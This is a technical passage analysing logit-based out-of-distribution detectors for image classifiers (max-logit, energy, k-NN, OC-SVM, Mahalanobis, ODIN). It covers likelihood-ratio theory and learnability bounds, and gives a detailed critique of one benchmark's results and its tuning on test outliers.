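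The second term also equals $-\log p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the top softmax probability. The term is 0.01 when $p_{\max}$ is 0.99, 0.11 when $p_{\max}$ is 0.9 and 0.69 when $p_{\max}$ is 0.5. If two images have top probabilities of at least 0.9, energy and max-logit can rank them differently only when the images' largest logits differ by less than 0.11.

Energy's sensitivity to each logit is that logit's softmax probability, so for an image with a top probability of 0.99, the other logits have a combined weight of 0.01. Raising each of them by 0.1 changes the energy by only about 0.001.

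When two images have the same largest logit, energy rates the one with the less certain prediction as more familiar, while max-softmax does the opposite. For example, logits of (10, 10, −5) give a negative energy of 10.69, while (10, −5, −5) gives almost exactly 10. If predictions tend to be less certain for outliers than for familiar images with the same largest logit, the term that energy adds to the largest logit makes detection worse.

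Measured differences between energy and max-logit are as small as expected from the formula. With one threshold for all inputs, Guarrera and colleagues report average missed detection rates for the two scores that are within 0.01 of each other on all seven classifiers. Energy is better on three and worse on two. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) found an average AUROC of 0.806 for energy and 0.810 for max-logit on five other networks. The much larger gain that Liu and colleagues found for energy was over max-softmax.

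### Which class comes second

The example of cats A and B shows that a score can use every logit and still ignore which class each one belongs to. With ten classes, the nine logits below the top one can be assigned to the remaining classes in 362,880 ways, and max-logit, max-softmax, energy and the entropy of the softmax probabilities are each the same for every assignment. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class makes the decision depend on which class has the highest logit, but not on which has the second highest.

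k-NN and OC-SVM do respond to the arrangement, but how much this helps depends on the outliers. Suppose that dog comes second for 80% of cat photographs and truck for 1%, and that the outliers the classifier labels as cats have second places spread evenly over the other nine classes, about 11% each. Truck in second place is then 11 times as common among the outliers as among real cats, and dog is about seven times less common. A detector that used these frequencies could catch outliers that no symmetric score would.

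Suppose the outliers are foxes, and dog comes second for 80% of them too. The arrangement might then contain no useful information. The training images are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to determine which case applies.

### The best possible detector on logits

Let $p_{\text{in}}(z)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(z)$ be the probability densities of logit vectors from ID and OOD inputs. The likelihood ratio is

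$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}.$$

Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that thresholding this ratio is the best way to decide between two known distributions. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, apply this result to OOD detection. Of all detectors that read only logits and flag 5% of ID inputs, the one that flags the inputs with the highest ratio detects the most outliers.

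Flagging a small region of logit space adds false alarms in proportion to $p_{\text{in}}$ and catches outliers in proportion to $p_{\text{out}}$. With false alarms limited to 5%, a detector therefore catches the most outliers by flagging the regions where the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ is highest. This holds for every limit, so the likelihood ratio also has the highest possible AUROC, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out. Any score that always rises with the ratio ranks inputs in the same order and is just as good. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses this fact in the related problem of deciding when a classifier should decline to answer.

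The result partly supports Guarrera and colleagues. Max-logit is a function of the logit vector, so the best function of that vector can't do worse. It does better unless max-logit and the ratio rank inputs in the same order.

But the ratio contains $p_{\text{out}}$, and k-NN and OC-SVM are fitted to ID data alone. A k-NN detector in effect estimates only the denominator. If the $k$-th nearest of $n$ stored vectors lies at Euclidean distance $r_k$, the usual density estimate is

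$$\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(z) = \frac{k}{n\, V_K\, r_k^K},$$

where $V_K$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $K$ dimensions. A large distance means a low density. Ranking by distance therefore matches ranking by the likelihood ratio only if $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, meaning that outliers are equally likely to fall anywhere in the space. Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, make this point about both k-NN and the Mahalanobis score. An OC-SVM relies on something similar, because the small region it fits keeps out most outliers only if they are spread widely.

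Sun and colleagues prove that k-NN makes the same decisions as the optimal rule computed from estimated densities. Their theorem assumes that outliers are spread evenly over the region where the estimated ID density is below the detector's own cutoff. The theorem makes the assumption behind k-NN precise, but gives no reason to expect real outliers to meet it.

Whether outliers are "spread evenly" also depends on how the vectors are represented. Replacing every logit with its cube, for example, stretches some parts of the space and compresses others. This changes the ID and outlier densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. But a detector that uses only the ID density can rank the same images differently after the change. Choosing a distance metric or rescaling the vectors is therefore partly a guess about how outliers are distributed.

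The guess can matter a lot. When Sun and colleagues did not divide each feature vector by its length, k-NN's missed detection rate on ImageNet rose by 61 percentage points. Familiar images have longer feature vectors than outliers, so they can lie far from each other while outliers look close. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a Gaussian kernel also failed to separate ID from OOD features until they normalised the lengths.

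### A case where max-logit wins

In a hypothetical example, only the largest logit varies between images that a classifier labels as cats. This logit is normally distributed, with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 for real cats and mean 6 and standard deviation 1 for outliers. The one-class detector has unlimited training data, so it has the exact ID density.

Max-logit flags the 5% of cats with the lowest logits, which puts its cutoff at 6.71, and it misses 24% of the outliers. The density detector flags logits that are rare among cats, so it splits its 5% between logits below 6.08 and logits above 13.92, and it misses 47% of the outliers. Half of its false alarms are cats with unusually large logits, a range that contains no outliers. The likelihood ratio also misses about 24%, so the fixed score is practically optimal here, while the density detector falls well short even with a perfectly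 fitted density.

If the outliers instead have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 1, the density detector misses 14% of them and max-logit misses essentially all of them. No single detector is best against both groups. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) states that the Neyman–Pearson result covers one specified alternative, and that when there are many possible alternatives, usually no detector is the most powerful against all of them.

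Outliers can even have a higher ID density than familiar inputs. In Lin and Gu's one-dimensional example, ID inputs and outliers are both centred on zero, with variances of 1 and 0.01 respectively. Ranking by ID density then gives an AUROC of only 0.06, because almost every outlier is closer to zero than a typical ID input. Zhang and Wischik describe a similar result from real images, where models of pixel density trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher densities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. Logits may behave differently from pixels, but the result shows that unfamiliar images needn't lie in sparse regions.

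One remedy is to estimate the numerator too. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) approximates the ratio without estimating either density, but needs substitute outliers. Lin and Gu used Wikipedia as the substitute for text classifiers. They subtracted half the k-NN distance to the Wikipedia texts from the k-NN distance to the training texts, so inputs resembling Wikipedia received higher outlier scores. Across four datasets, this lowered the average FPR95 from 17.4% to 14.9%. The gain depends on how closely the substitutes resemble the actual outliers.

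### When ID data alone are enough

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm that sees only ID data can come arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it as the data grow. It has to do so for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. They prove several negative results, both for the error rate and for AUROC:

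- If every combination is allowed, no algorithm succeeds, except in trivial cases where there is nothing to choose between.
- Overlap between ID and OOD inputs generally rules out success. In the overlap, the choice with the lowest error depends on how common outliers are, which ID data do not show.
- Even without overlap, success is impossible under mild conditions if the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of functions is.

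They also show that if there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, an algorithm can learn to minimise the error rate if and only if a compatibility condition holds. This condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single detector comes close to the lowest possible error on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. In the logit example, no single cutoff rule does this for both outliers centred on 6 and outliers centred on 15, since both groups overlap with the cats.

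*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that even when outliers don't overlap with familiar inputs, no family of detectors, however flexible, is guaranteed to learn to tell them apart. A finite training set always leaves gaps between its examples, and the outliers might all be in one of those gaps. A detector that accepts inputs in the gaps may miss every outlier, but one that rejects them may also reject many familiar inputs.

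The problem becomes solvable if every outlier lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input. The detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. If the ID inputs also fit within a region of known diameter, a sufficient number of training examples can be calculated in advance. The problem is also solvable without a minimum distance if ID and OOD inputs don't overlap and the density of one of them changes no faster than a known rate.

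Garov and Chaudhuri's detector is k-NN with $k = 1$ and the cutoff set at $\tau$. This is encouraging for k-NN, but developers don't know $\tau$ and instead set the cutoff to accept 95% of ID images. If that cutoff is larger than $\tau$, the guarantee against missed outliers no longer holds. The guarantee also requires a gap in the space where the detector measures distance, and a gap between images may not carry over to their logits, because images that look nothing like each other can have the same logits.

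The negative results concern the worst case, so they don't show that detectors must fail on ordinary photographs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. The theorems also don't establish whether k-NN or max-logit is better on a given set of outliers.

### More classes, fewer examples

Garov and Chaudhuri's proof shows how the number of dimensions enters. They divide the region containing the ID data into cubes so small that any two points in the same cube are within $\tau$ of each other. One training example in a cube is then enough for the detector to accept the whole cube. In $K$ dimensions, with ID data of diameter at most $R$, the number of cubes is below

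$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt{K}\,R}{\tau}\right)^K.$$

For $R = 2\tau$ this is about $10^{11}$ with ten classes and $10^{160}$ with 100. Real logit vectors occupy only a tiny fraction of these cubes, so a training set far smaller than the bound can be enough. But we can conclude very little from the guarantee about a detector with 50,000 stored vectors.

A similar calculation applies to k-NN. The volume of a ball grows with the $K$-th power of its radius, so if the data fill all $K$ dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbours takes $2^K$ times as many examples. That is about 1,000 times as many with ten classes, 9 trillion with 43 and $10^{30}$ with 100. Datasets with more classes also usually have fewer examples per class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, which is 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10 and 500 in CIFAR-100.

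More dimensions also make a single odd logit harder to notice. Suppose the $K$ logits vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two random vectors then has a mean of $2K$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8K}$. If one logit is off by $\delta$, the average squared distance rises by $\delta^2$. That rise equals two standard deviations when $\delta$ is about 4.2 with ten classes, or about 7.5 with 100.

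Yang, Kim and Bahk point to a further problem called hubness. In high-dimensional spaces, a few stored points can become nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of other points, which can make outliers look close to the training data.

An OC-SVM has the same problem. With a Gaussian kernel, it depends on the same distances. With the cubic kernel of the earlier examples, its score is a weighted sum of all products of three logits, plus a constant. There are 220 such products for ten classes, 14,190 for 43 and 171,700 for 100. With 100 classes there are more weights than training images, so the data can't determine all the weights separately, although the OC-SVM's penalty on $\|w\|$ constrains them.

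These calculations probably overstate the difficulty, because logits don't vary independently. Cat and dog logits tend to rise together, for example, so the vectors fill fewer than $K$ dimensions. Still, max-logit requires no density estimate, only a cutoff on a single number. This may partly explain why k-NN does worse than max-logit on classifiers with 43 and 100 classes when all inputs share one threshold.

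### What the logits have lost

The last layer computes the logits from the features $f(x)$ as $z = W f(x) + b$, where $W$ has one row of weights per class and $b$ is a constant vector. With 512 features and ten classes, at least 502 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. With 100 classes there are at least 412. Input Q, the outlier with the same logits as a typical cat, differed from that cat only in such a direction.

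Any detector on logits is also a detector on features, because it can compute the logits first. The best detector on features is therefore at least as good as the best one on logits. The likelihood ratios are related by

$$\Lambda_{\text{logits}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\Lambda_{\text{features}}(f(x)) \,\big|\, W f(x) + b = z\big],$$

which means that the ratio for a logit vector is the average of the feature ratios over all ID inputs with those logits. Suppose that two feature vectors, equally common among ID inputs, are the only ones that lead to a certain logit vector. One has a ratio of 10, which is strong evidence of an outlier, and the other has a ratio of 0.1. A detector on logits has to give both a ratio of 5.05, no matter how many training examples it stores.

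Yang, Kim and Bahk split each feature vector into a part that points along the weights of the predicted class and a remainder at right angles to it. For familiar images of one class, the remainders tend to point in a similar direction, while those of outliers do not. The remainder doesn't affect the predicted class's logit, but with ten classes, up to nine directions within it can still change the other logits. The classifier therefore doesn't discard all of the remainder, although they describe it that way. A k-NN detector on the full logit vector may be able to use some of the signal they found, although max-logit can't.

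More information doesn't guarantee a better detector in practice, since k-NN on features has to work in 512 dimensions instead of ten. Sun and colleagues tested a similar trade-off on ImageNet by comparing k-NN on 2,048 normalised features with k-NN on a 128-number summary that the network computes from those features during training. The full features did better on every outlier set, so in that case the benefit of the extra information outweighed the difficulty of working in more dimensions.

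## The main benchmark comparison and its results

Guarrera and colleagues compared detectors as a secondary part of a paper about thresholds. Their abstract discusses only thresholds and label shift, a change in how common each class is among the inputs. They propose a separate threshold for each predicted class, and they ran seven detectors with and without these per-class thresholds to show that the idea works for more than one score. They briefly note that the learned detectors did well in one of the resulting tables. The comparison is still useful because k-NN and OC-SVM used the same logits as max-logit and energy and were tested on the same outliers.

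### The classifiers and the outliers

The study used seven pre-trained classifiers. Four were trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with one WideResNet and one DenseNet for each dataset. A DenseNet is a network whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. The other three were a WideResNet for SVHN (house numbers), an AlexNet (an older and simpler network) for GTSRB (road signs), and a DenseNet for ImageNet.

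The CIFAR and GTSRB classifiers each faced 19 sets of outliers:

- photographs of animals, fish and fruit, and a set of anime faces (four sets)
- scenes from Places365, iSUN and LSUN, the last in a cropped and a resized version (four sets)
- Office-Home, which shows everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs (four sets)
- PACS, which shows seven categories such as elephants and guitars as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches (four sets)
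- close-ups of textures, and the SVHN house numbers (two sets)
- jigsaws, made by cutting training images into nine tiles, rotating the tiles and shuffling them (one set)

Guarrera and colleagues tested the SVHN classifier on 18 outlier sets, leaving out house numbers because they can't be outliers for it, and the ImageNet classifier on eight. Most sets have close to 10,000 images, but the smallest, the PACS photographs, has 1,282. They also standardised the pixel values of familiar and unfamiliar images so that a detector couldn't separate them by brightness alone.

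They set each detector's threshold at the usual 95% and averaged its missed detection rates over the outlier sets, weighting every set equally. Eight of the 19 sets come from Office-Home and PACS, so a detector that happens to suit those two collections gets a considerably better average.

Some of the outliers seem to belong to CIFAR-10 classes. Guarrera and colleagues removed cats, dogs and horses from the animal photographs and the PACS photographs, but apparently not from the PACS paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their study includes 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, which are the full PACS totals given in *Using Diffusion Models as Generative Replay in Continual Federated Learning* (2024). Some of these images show dogs and horses. If a CIFAR-10 network recognises a sketched horse as a horse and the detector accepts it, this counts as a missed detection.

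The problem is worse for CIFAR-100. Rapidata, a data-labelling company, lists seven classes in the animal set besides cats, dogs and horses. Five of them (butterflies, cows, elephants, spiders and squirrels) are also in the CIFAR-100 class list published by its creator, Krizhevsky. CIFAR-100 also has several classes of fish and fruit. Its beds, bottles, chairs, couches and keyboards are all among the 65 object categories in Hugging Face's *Office Home*. The study lists the same outlier sets with the same sizes for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it probably kept these images for both.

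Overlap of this kind raises every detector's missed detection rate, but perhaps not equally. *In or Out?* (2023) gives examples from ImageNet in which a strong classifier confidently and correctly names familiar objects in supposed outliers and is penalised for it. A detector that is good at recognising familiar content could rank lower for the same reason. The CIFAR-100 rates below are therefore less trustworthy than the others, both as absolute numbers and as a ranking.

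### Average results

These are the average missed detection rates with one threshold for all inputs. A detector that flagged images at random would score 0.95.

| Classifier | Classes | Max-logit | Energy | k-NN | OC-SVM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 10 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 10 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
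| GTSRB, AlexNet | 43 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

k-NN beats both energy and max-logit on all three ten-class classifiers. Compared with energy, it lets through 3 fewer outliers per hundred on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, 6 fewer on the DenseNet and 2 fewer on SVHN. On the other three classifiers it lets through 17, 4 and 8 more. Its losses are larger than its gains, and on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet it even does worse than max-softmax, the weakest of the simple scores, which misses 0.77.

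OC-SVM does worse. It beats energy on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, by 1 and 3 points, and loses to it on the other four. On house numbers, an easy task, OC-SVM has a miss rate of 0.14, compared with 0.09 for max-softmax. On road signs its miss rate is 0.83, compared with 0.50 for max-softmax. The two learned detectors differ by 34 points on road signs, about twice the gap between k-NN and energy, so it makes little sense to judge learned detectors as a group.

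ODIN does better than every other detector in the table on the three classifiers with more than ten classes. Its miss rate is 0.25 on road signs, 0.67 on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet and 0.62 on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) similarly reports an average FPR95 of 56% for ODIN on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, against 68% for energy and 75% for Mahalanobis. But on the SVHN classifier, ODIN's miss rate is 0.17, nearly twice that of max-softmax, even though both start from the same softmax probability.

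Over the six classifiers, the average miss rate is 0.41 for ODIN, 0.44 for max-logit and energy, 0.47 for k-NN, 0.53 for Mahalanobis, and 0.54 for OC-SVM and max-softmax. These averages give only a rough comparison because the classifiers differ so much. k-NN's rank depends heavily on which classifiers are included, and it would come first with only the ten-class ones.

Guarrera and colleagues didn't run the learned detectors at the scale of ImageNet, so the comparison provides no evidence about how they perform on logit vectors with a thousand entries. They didn't run ODIN or Mahalanobis on ImageNet either. The miss rates there were 0.57 for max-logit, 0.58 for energy and 0.64 for max-softmax.

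### The 19 outlier sets one at a time

Guarrera and colleagues give separate results for each outlier set on one classifier, the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. The table below shows the missed detection rates with a single threshold. The last column is the Wasserstein distance between the logits of CIFAR-10 images and those of the outliers, and the rows run from the smallest distance to the largest.

| Outlier set | Energy | k-NN | OC-SVM | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Distance |
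|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Places365 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 134 |
| PACS photographs | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 135 |
| PACS paintings | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 138 |
| PACS cartoons | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 150 |
| Office-Home art | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 151 |
| Fish | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 158 |
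| Jigsaws | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 159 |
| Textures | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 160 |
| Office-Home photographs | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 163 |
| Office-Home products | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 170 |
| Anime faces | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 174 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 178 |
| PACS sketches | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 178 |
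| Fruit | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 181 |
| Office-Home clip art | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 182 |
| iSUN | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 187 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 193 |
| SVHN | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 214 |

k-NN beats energy on 15 of the 19 sets, ties on clip art, and loses on animals, cropped LSUN scenes and products. This is fairly consistent, and none of its three losses is larger than 3 points. Most of the wins are small too, though. Seven of them are by exactly 2 points, while five sets (house numbers, fruit, anime faces, textures and jigsaws) contribute wins of 8 to 10 points each. Those five account for about 70% of k-NN's overall lead.

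OC-SVM beats energy on 12 of the 19 sets, ties on three and loses on four. Half of its wins are by a single point. Its largest gain over energy is 5 points, on anime faces, where k-NN gains 9. Overall, k-NN does better than OC-SVM on 15 sets, so there is little reason to prefer OC-SVM on this classifier.

The five large wins for k-NN have no obvious common feature. They came on both natural photographs and artificial images, and on both the set farthest from CIFAR-10 and one near the middle. The jigsaws are the most suggestive case, because each one contains pieces of a real CIFAR-10 image in the wrong places and could plausibly produce fairly high logits for classes that seldom have high logits together. A detector that compares whole logit vectors should have an advantage on such images. This is a guess, since the published rates don't show whether the jigsaws' logits follow this pattern.

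### Where Mahalanobis wins and where it fails

Mahalanobis has the most uneven results in the table. It misses 17% of the textures, while k-NN, the next best of the seven detectors, misses 44%. It is also clearly the best on house numbers (0.16) and clip art (0.12). But it misses more than 80% of the PACS photographs, 80% of the animals and 69% of the Places365 scenes. It does worse than max-softmax on six of the 19 sets.

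The wins show that the features contain evidence about some outliers that the logit detectors miss. An unusual texture could well differ from CIFAR-10 mainly in directions that the last layer discards. Mahalanobis also changes the image before scoring it, which may account for part of the gain. But ODIN makes a similar change and still misses 55% of the textures, so the change alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

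The Mahalanobis score's failures are harder to explain. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) finds that the score often fails on outliers that resemble the training classes in meaning. This fits the failures on the animals and on the PACS photographs, which include elephants and giraffes. The paper's fix subtracts a second distance, measured from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, so that deviations common to every kind of image cancel out. It raised AUROC by up to 15 points on a genomics task. But resemblance in meaning doesn't explain why Mahalanobis misses 65% of the jigsaws and 55% of the sketches, which look nothing like ordinary photographs.

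Some of the unevenness may come from the networks. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compares two similar ImageNet models with about the same accuracy on the same outliers and reports a false positive rate of 58% for one and 31% for the other. It attributes much of this kind of variation to the length of the feature vectors, which differs between images in a way the Gaussian assumption doesn't allow for. This might help explain why Mahalanobis ties for first on the SVHN classifier but misses 75% of the outliers on the road-sign classifier.

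Liu and colleagues tested the same pre-trained CIFAR-10 WideResNet on six of these 19 sets. Their energy results agree with those of Guarrera and colleagues to within a point on every set. Their Mahalanobis results follow the same pattern, with 15% missed on textures, 13% on house numbers and 69% on Places365, but are up to 13 points higher on the LSUN and iSUN scenes. So Mahalanobis depends more on how it is set up than energy does. In *RankOOD* (2025), which reports AUROC for CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis again beats max-softmax on textures (0.927 to 0.899) and loses on Places365 (0.849 to 0.889). The two are almost equal there on house numbers, so Mahalanobis's advantage on that set seems to be less general.

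The choice of outlier sets can decide whether Mahalanobis looks better or worse than energy. Guarrera and colleagues' rates average 0.32 for Mahalanobis and 0.33 for energy on the six sets that both studies used, but 0.51 and 0.41 on the other 13. A researcher who had tested only the usual six would have found the two methods about equal. k-NN has lower average rates than energy in both groups, 0.29 on the six and 0.38 on the 13, so for this classifier its lead doesn't depend on which group is used.

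Results on CIFAR-100 show the same sensitivity. Liu and colleagues found that Mahalanobis missed 54% of the outliers in their six sets, while energy missed 74%. Guarrera and colleagues used 19 sets and found that Mahalanobis missed 70% and energy 73%. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports more generally that the rankings of methods are inconsistent across datasets, and it finds no clear best method even after averaging.

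### Do learned detectors "usually" do better?

Guarrera and colleagues conclude that k-NN and OC-SVM "usually give better performance" than max-logit, energy and Mahalanobis. They call their analysis a best case for the learned detectors, whose settings they chose using results on these same outliers. They still take the finding as a sign that using every logit helps.

The paper's averages for all six classifiers don't support the word "usually" in the sentence. k-NN beats energy on three of the six and OC-SVM on two, and both lose to energy on every classifier with more than ten classes. The sentence refers to the results for one ten-class classifier, the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, and describes those fairly. On that classifier, k-NN has the lowest rate of the four outright on 12 of the 19 sets, and OC-SVM beats energy on most of them.

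The CIFAR-100 results may be somewhat unfair to the learned detectors, because Guarrera and colleagues reused the settings they had found for CIFAR-10 and the outliers overlap with the CIFAR-100 classes. On the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, k-NN matches energy when each class has its own threshold, so part of its shortfall there comes from using a single threshold.

Despite these objections, the claim still fails for road signs. The learned detectors had settings chosen for that classifier, and the outliers are animals, scenes and household objects, which overlap very little with road signs. k-NN still missed 49% of the outliers, while energy missed 32%. This is the strongest single piece of evidence against the general claim, because k-NN did much worse than energy even though the procedure favoured k-NN.

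The results are weaker evidence that the number of classes is the cause. The road-sign classifier is the only one with 43 classes, but it is also the only AlexNet and the only one trained on road signs, and any of these differences could be responsible. The CIFAR results are closer to a controlled comparison because the network designs and the number of training images stay the same while the classes increase from ten to 100. With ten classes, k-NN leads energy by 3 points on the WideResNet and 6 on the DenseNet; with 100, it trails by 4 and 8. This would be expected if nearest neighbours become less informative in 100 dimensions. But the copied settings also changed the comparison, and the CIFAR-100 networks are much less accurate, which makes their logits less useful to any detector. Training classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-100 with 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes, and tuning each detector in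 the same way, could separate these causes.

### Misses and distance from the training data

The rates in the table vary much more between outlier sets than between detectors. Energy misses 8% of the cropped LSUN scenes and 62% of the PACS photographs, a difference of 54 points, while k-NN and energy differ by at most 10 points on any set. To investigate the variation between sets, Guarrera and colleagues measured how far each set lies from CIFAR-10, using two distances between collections of logit vectors.

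The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the vectors in one collection would have to move to turn it into the other. The energy distance, which is unrelated to the energy score, compares the average distance between vectors from different collections with that between vectors from the same collection. Both are zero if the two collections have the same distribution.

Detectors miss fewer outliers from datasets that are farther from the in-distribution data. With a single threshold, the correlation between Wasserstein distance and missed detection rate is −0.54 for max-softmax, −0.57 for max-logit, energy and ODIN, −0.60 for OC-SVM, −0.66 for k-NN and −0.72 for Mahalanobis. The correlations are nearly the same with the energy distance.

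Distance from CIFAR-10 is only loosely related to how much a detector misses. For k-NN the correlation is −0.66, so distance accounts for about 44% of the variation in its misses. Places365 and the PACS photographs are almost equally far from CIFAR-10, at 134 and 135, but k-NN misses 38% of one and 60% of the other. The house-number images are the farthest set, yet ODIN misses 44% of them, more than its average.

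The differences between detectors are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. With 19 sets, the 95% confidence interval for k-NN's correlation runs from about −0.29 to −0.86, and energy's from about −0.16 to −0.81. These intervals are too narrow because they treat the four PACS sets and the four Office-Home sets as unrelated. Mahalanobis has the strongest correlation even though it doesn't use the logits, which counts against the idea that k-NN follows the distance more closely than energy because it measures distances between logit vectors.

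Measuring the distance on logits is also somewhat circular. If a set's logits differ a lot from those of CIFAR-10, a detector that reads logits has more of a difference to detect, almost by definition. The distance therefore can't independently explain why some outliers are hard to detect, and nobody could compute it for outliers they haven't seen.

A different distance measure can change the order of the sets from nearest to farthest. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures distances from CIFAR-10 with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions. It puts Places365 and the textures in its far group because they are far from the mean of every CIFAR-10 class. It puts house numbers in the middle group, although they are the farthest when whole collections are compared. In the WideResNet's logits,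 Places365 is the second-nearest set and house numbers are the farthest.

The link between distance and difficulty may be stronger than these correlations suggest if researchers control what "distance" means. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorted images from a larger version of ImageNet into levels by how much their meaning differs from the training classes. For max-softmax, the correlation between this level and FPR95 was −0.98. A correlation across a few sorted levels is nearly always stronger than one across 19 unrelated collections, because sorting averages out most individual differences. The result still suggests that difference in meaning matters a great deal and that distance between logits captures it only partly.

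### Which logits a decision tree uses

Guarrera and colleagues also examined which logits help distinguish CIFAR-10 images from outliers. For each class the CIFAR-10 WideResNet can predict, they trained decision trees to make this distinction and looked at how much each of the ten logits contributed. They did this for 18 sets of outliers.

A decision tree splits the images again and again by asking whether some logit is above some value. It chooses splits that lower the Gini impurity, which for two groups is

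$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the share of outliers. The impurity is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 if all the images are of one kind. The Gini importance of a logit is its share of the total reduction, with each split weighted by the number of images it affects.

Suppose the network labels 100 real cats and 100 outliers as cats. A split on the cat logit separates them into one group with 90 cats and 10 outliers and another with 10 cats and 90 outliers. This lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.18. A second split, on the truck logit, divides the first group into one with 88 cats and 2 outliers and one with 2 cats and 8 outliers. This lowers the impurity by another 0.054, averaged over all 200 images. The cat logit has an importance of about 0.85 and the truck logit about 0.15.

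In the trees, the logit of the predicted class was almost always the most important. This is the largest logit, so the result supports max-logit as a sensible starting point. Some other logits were also highly important, which Guarrera and colleagues take as a reason to use methods that use all the logits.

That second step is weaker than it looks, because the trees were trained on labelled outliers, while the learned detectors in the comparison, k-NN and OC-SVM, were trained only on ID data. Even if the truck logit helps the trees, it may not help a detector trained without outliers. The trees are closer to the likelihood ratio, which needs both distributions, than to k-NN or OC-SVM.

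Gini importance is also an unreliable measure. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) explains that on the tree's training data, every split counts as an improvement, even a split on a variable unrelated to the answer. So a logit can appear to matter when it has only helped the tree fit noise. A single tree's importances can also change from one sample of the data to the next. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) tracks such changes over ten splits of each of its datasets.

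*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) describes two further problems. One is a bias towards variables with many possible cut points, which shouldn't matter much here because all ten logits are continuous. The other is masking, where one of several related variables receives the importance of the whole group. Masking probably matters here, since logits for similar classes tend to rise and fall together. If the tree splits on the dog logit first, the cat logit may then add little, even though splitting on it instead would have worked almost as well.

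Even accurate importances wouldn't show how many more outliers a detector could catch by using all ten logits. In the example above, the truck logit has an importance of 0.15, and the split on it catches 8 more outliers but also raises 2 more false alarms. With other numbers, the same importance could correspond to a much smaller gain. A more direct test would be to train one tree on the largest logit alone and another on all ten, then compare how many outliers each misses among images that weren't used to train either tree.

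## Why that comparison is a best case for learned detectors

Guarrera and colleagues tried hundreds of combinations of settings for k-NN and OC-SVM and kept the ones that worked best on the test data, including its outliers. They did no comparable search for max-logit and energy. A developer can't choose settings this way, because the outliers that will appear after deployment aren't available in advance. The published rates for the two learned detectors are therefore closer to the best those detectors could achieve than to what a developer should expect.

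### Tuning on the test outliers

For each classifier they tuned, the procedure had three steps:

1. Assume access to a validation set drawn from the same ID and OOD distributions as the test data.
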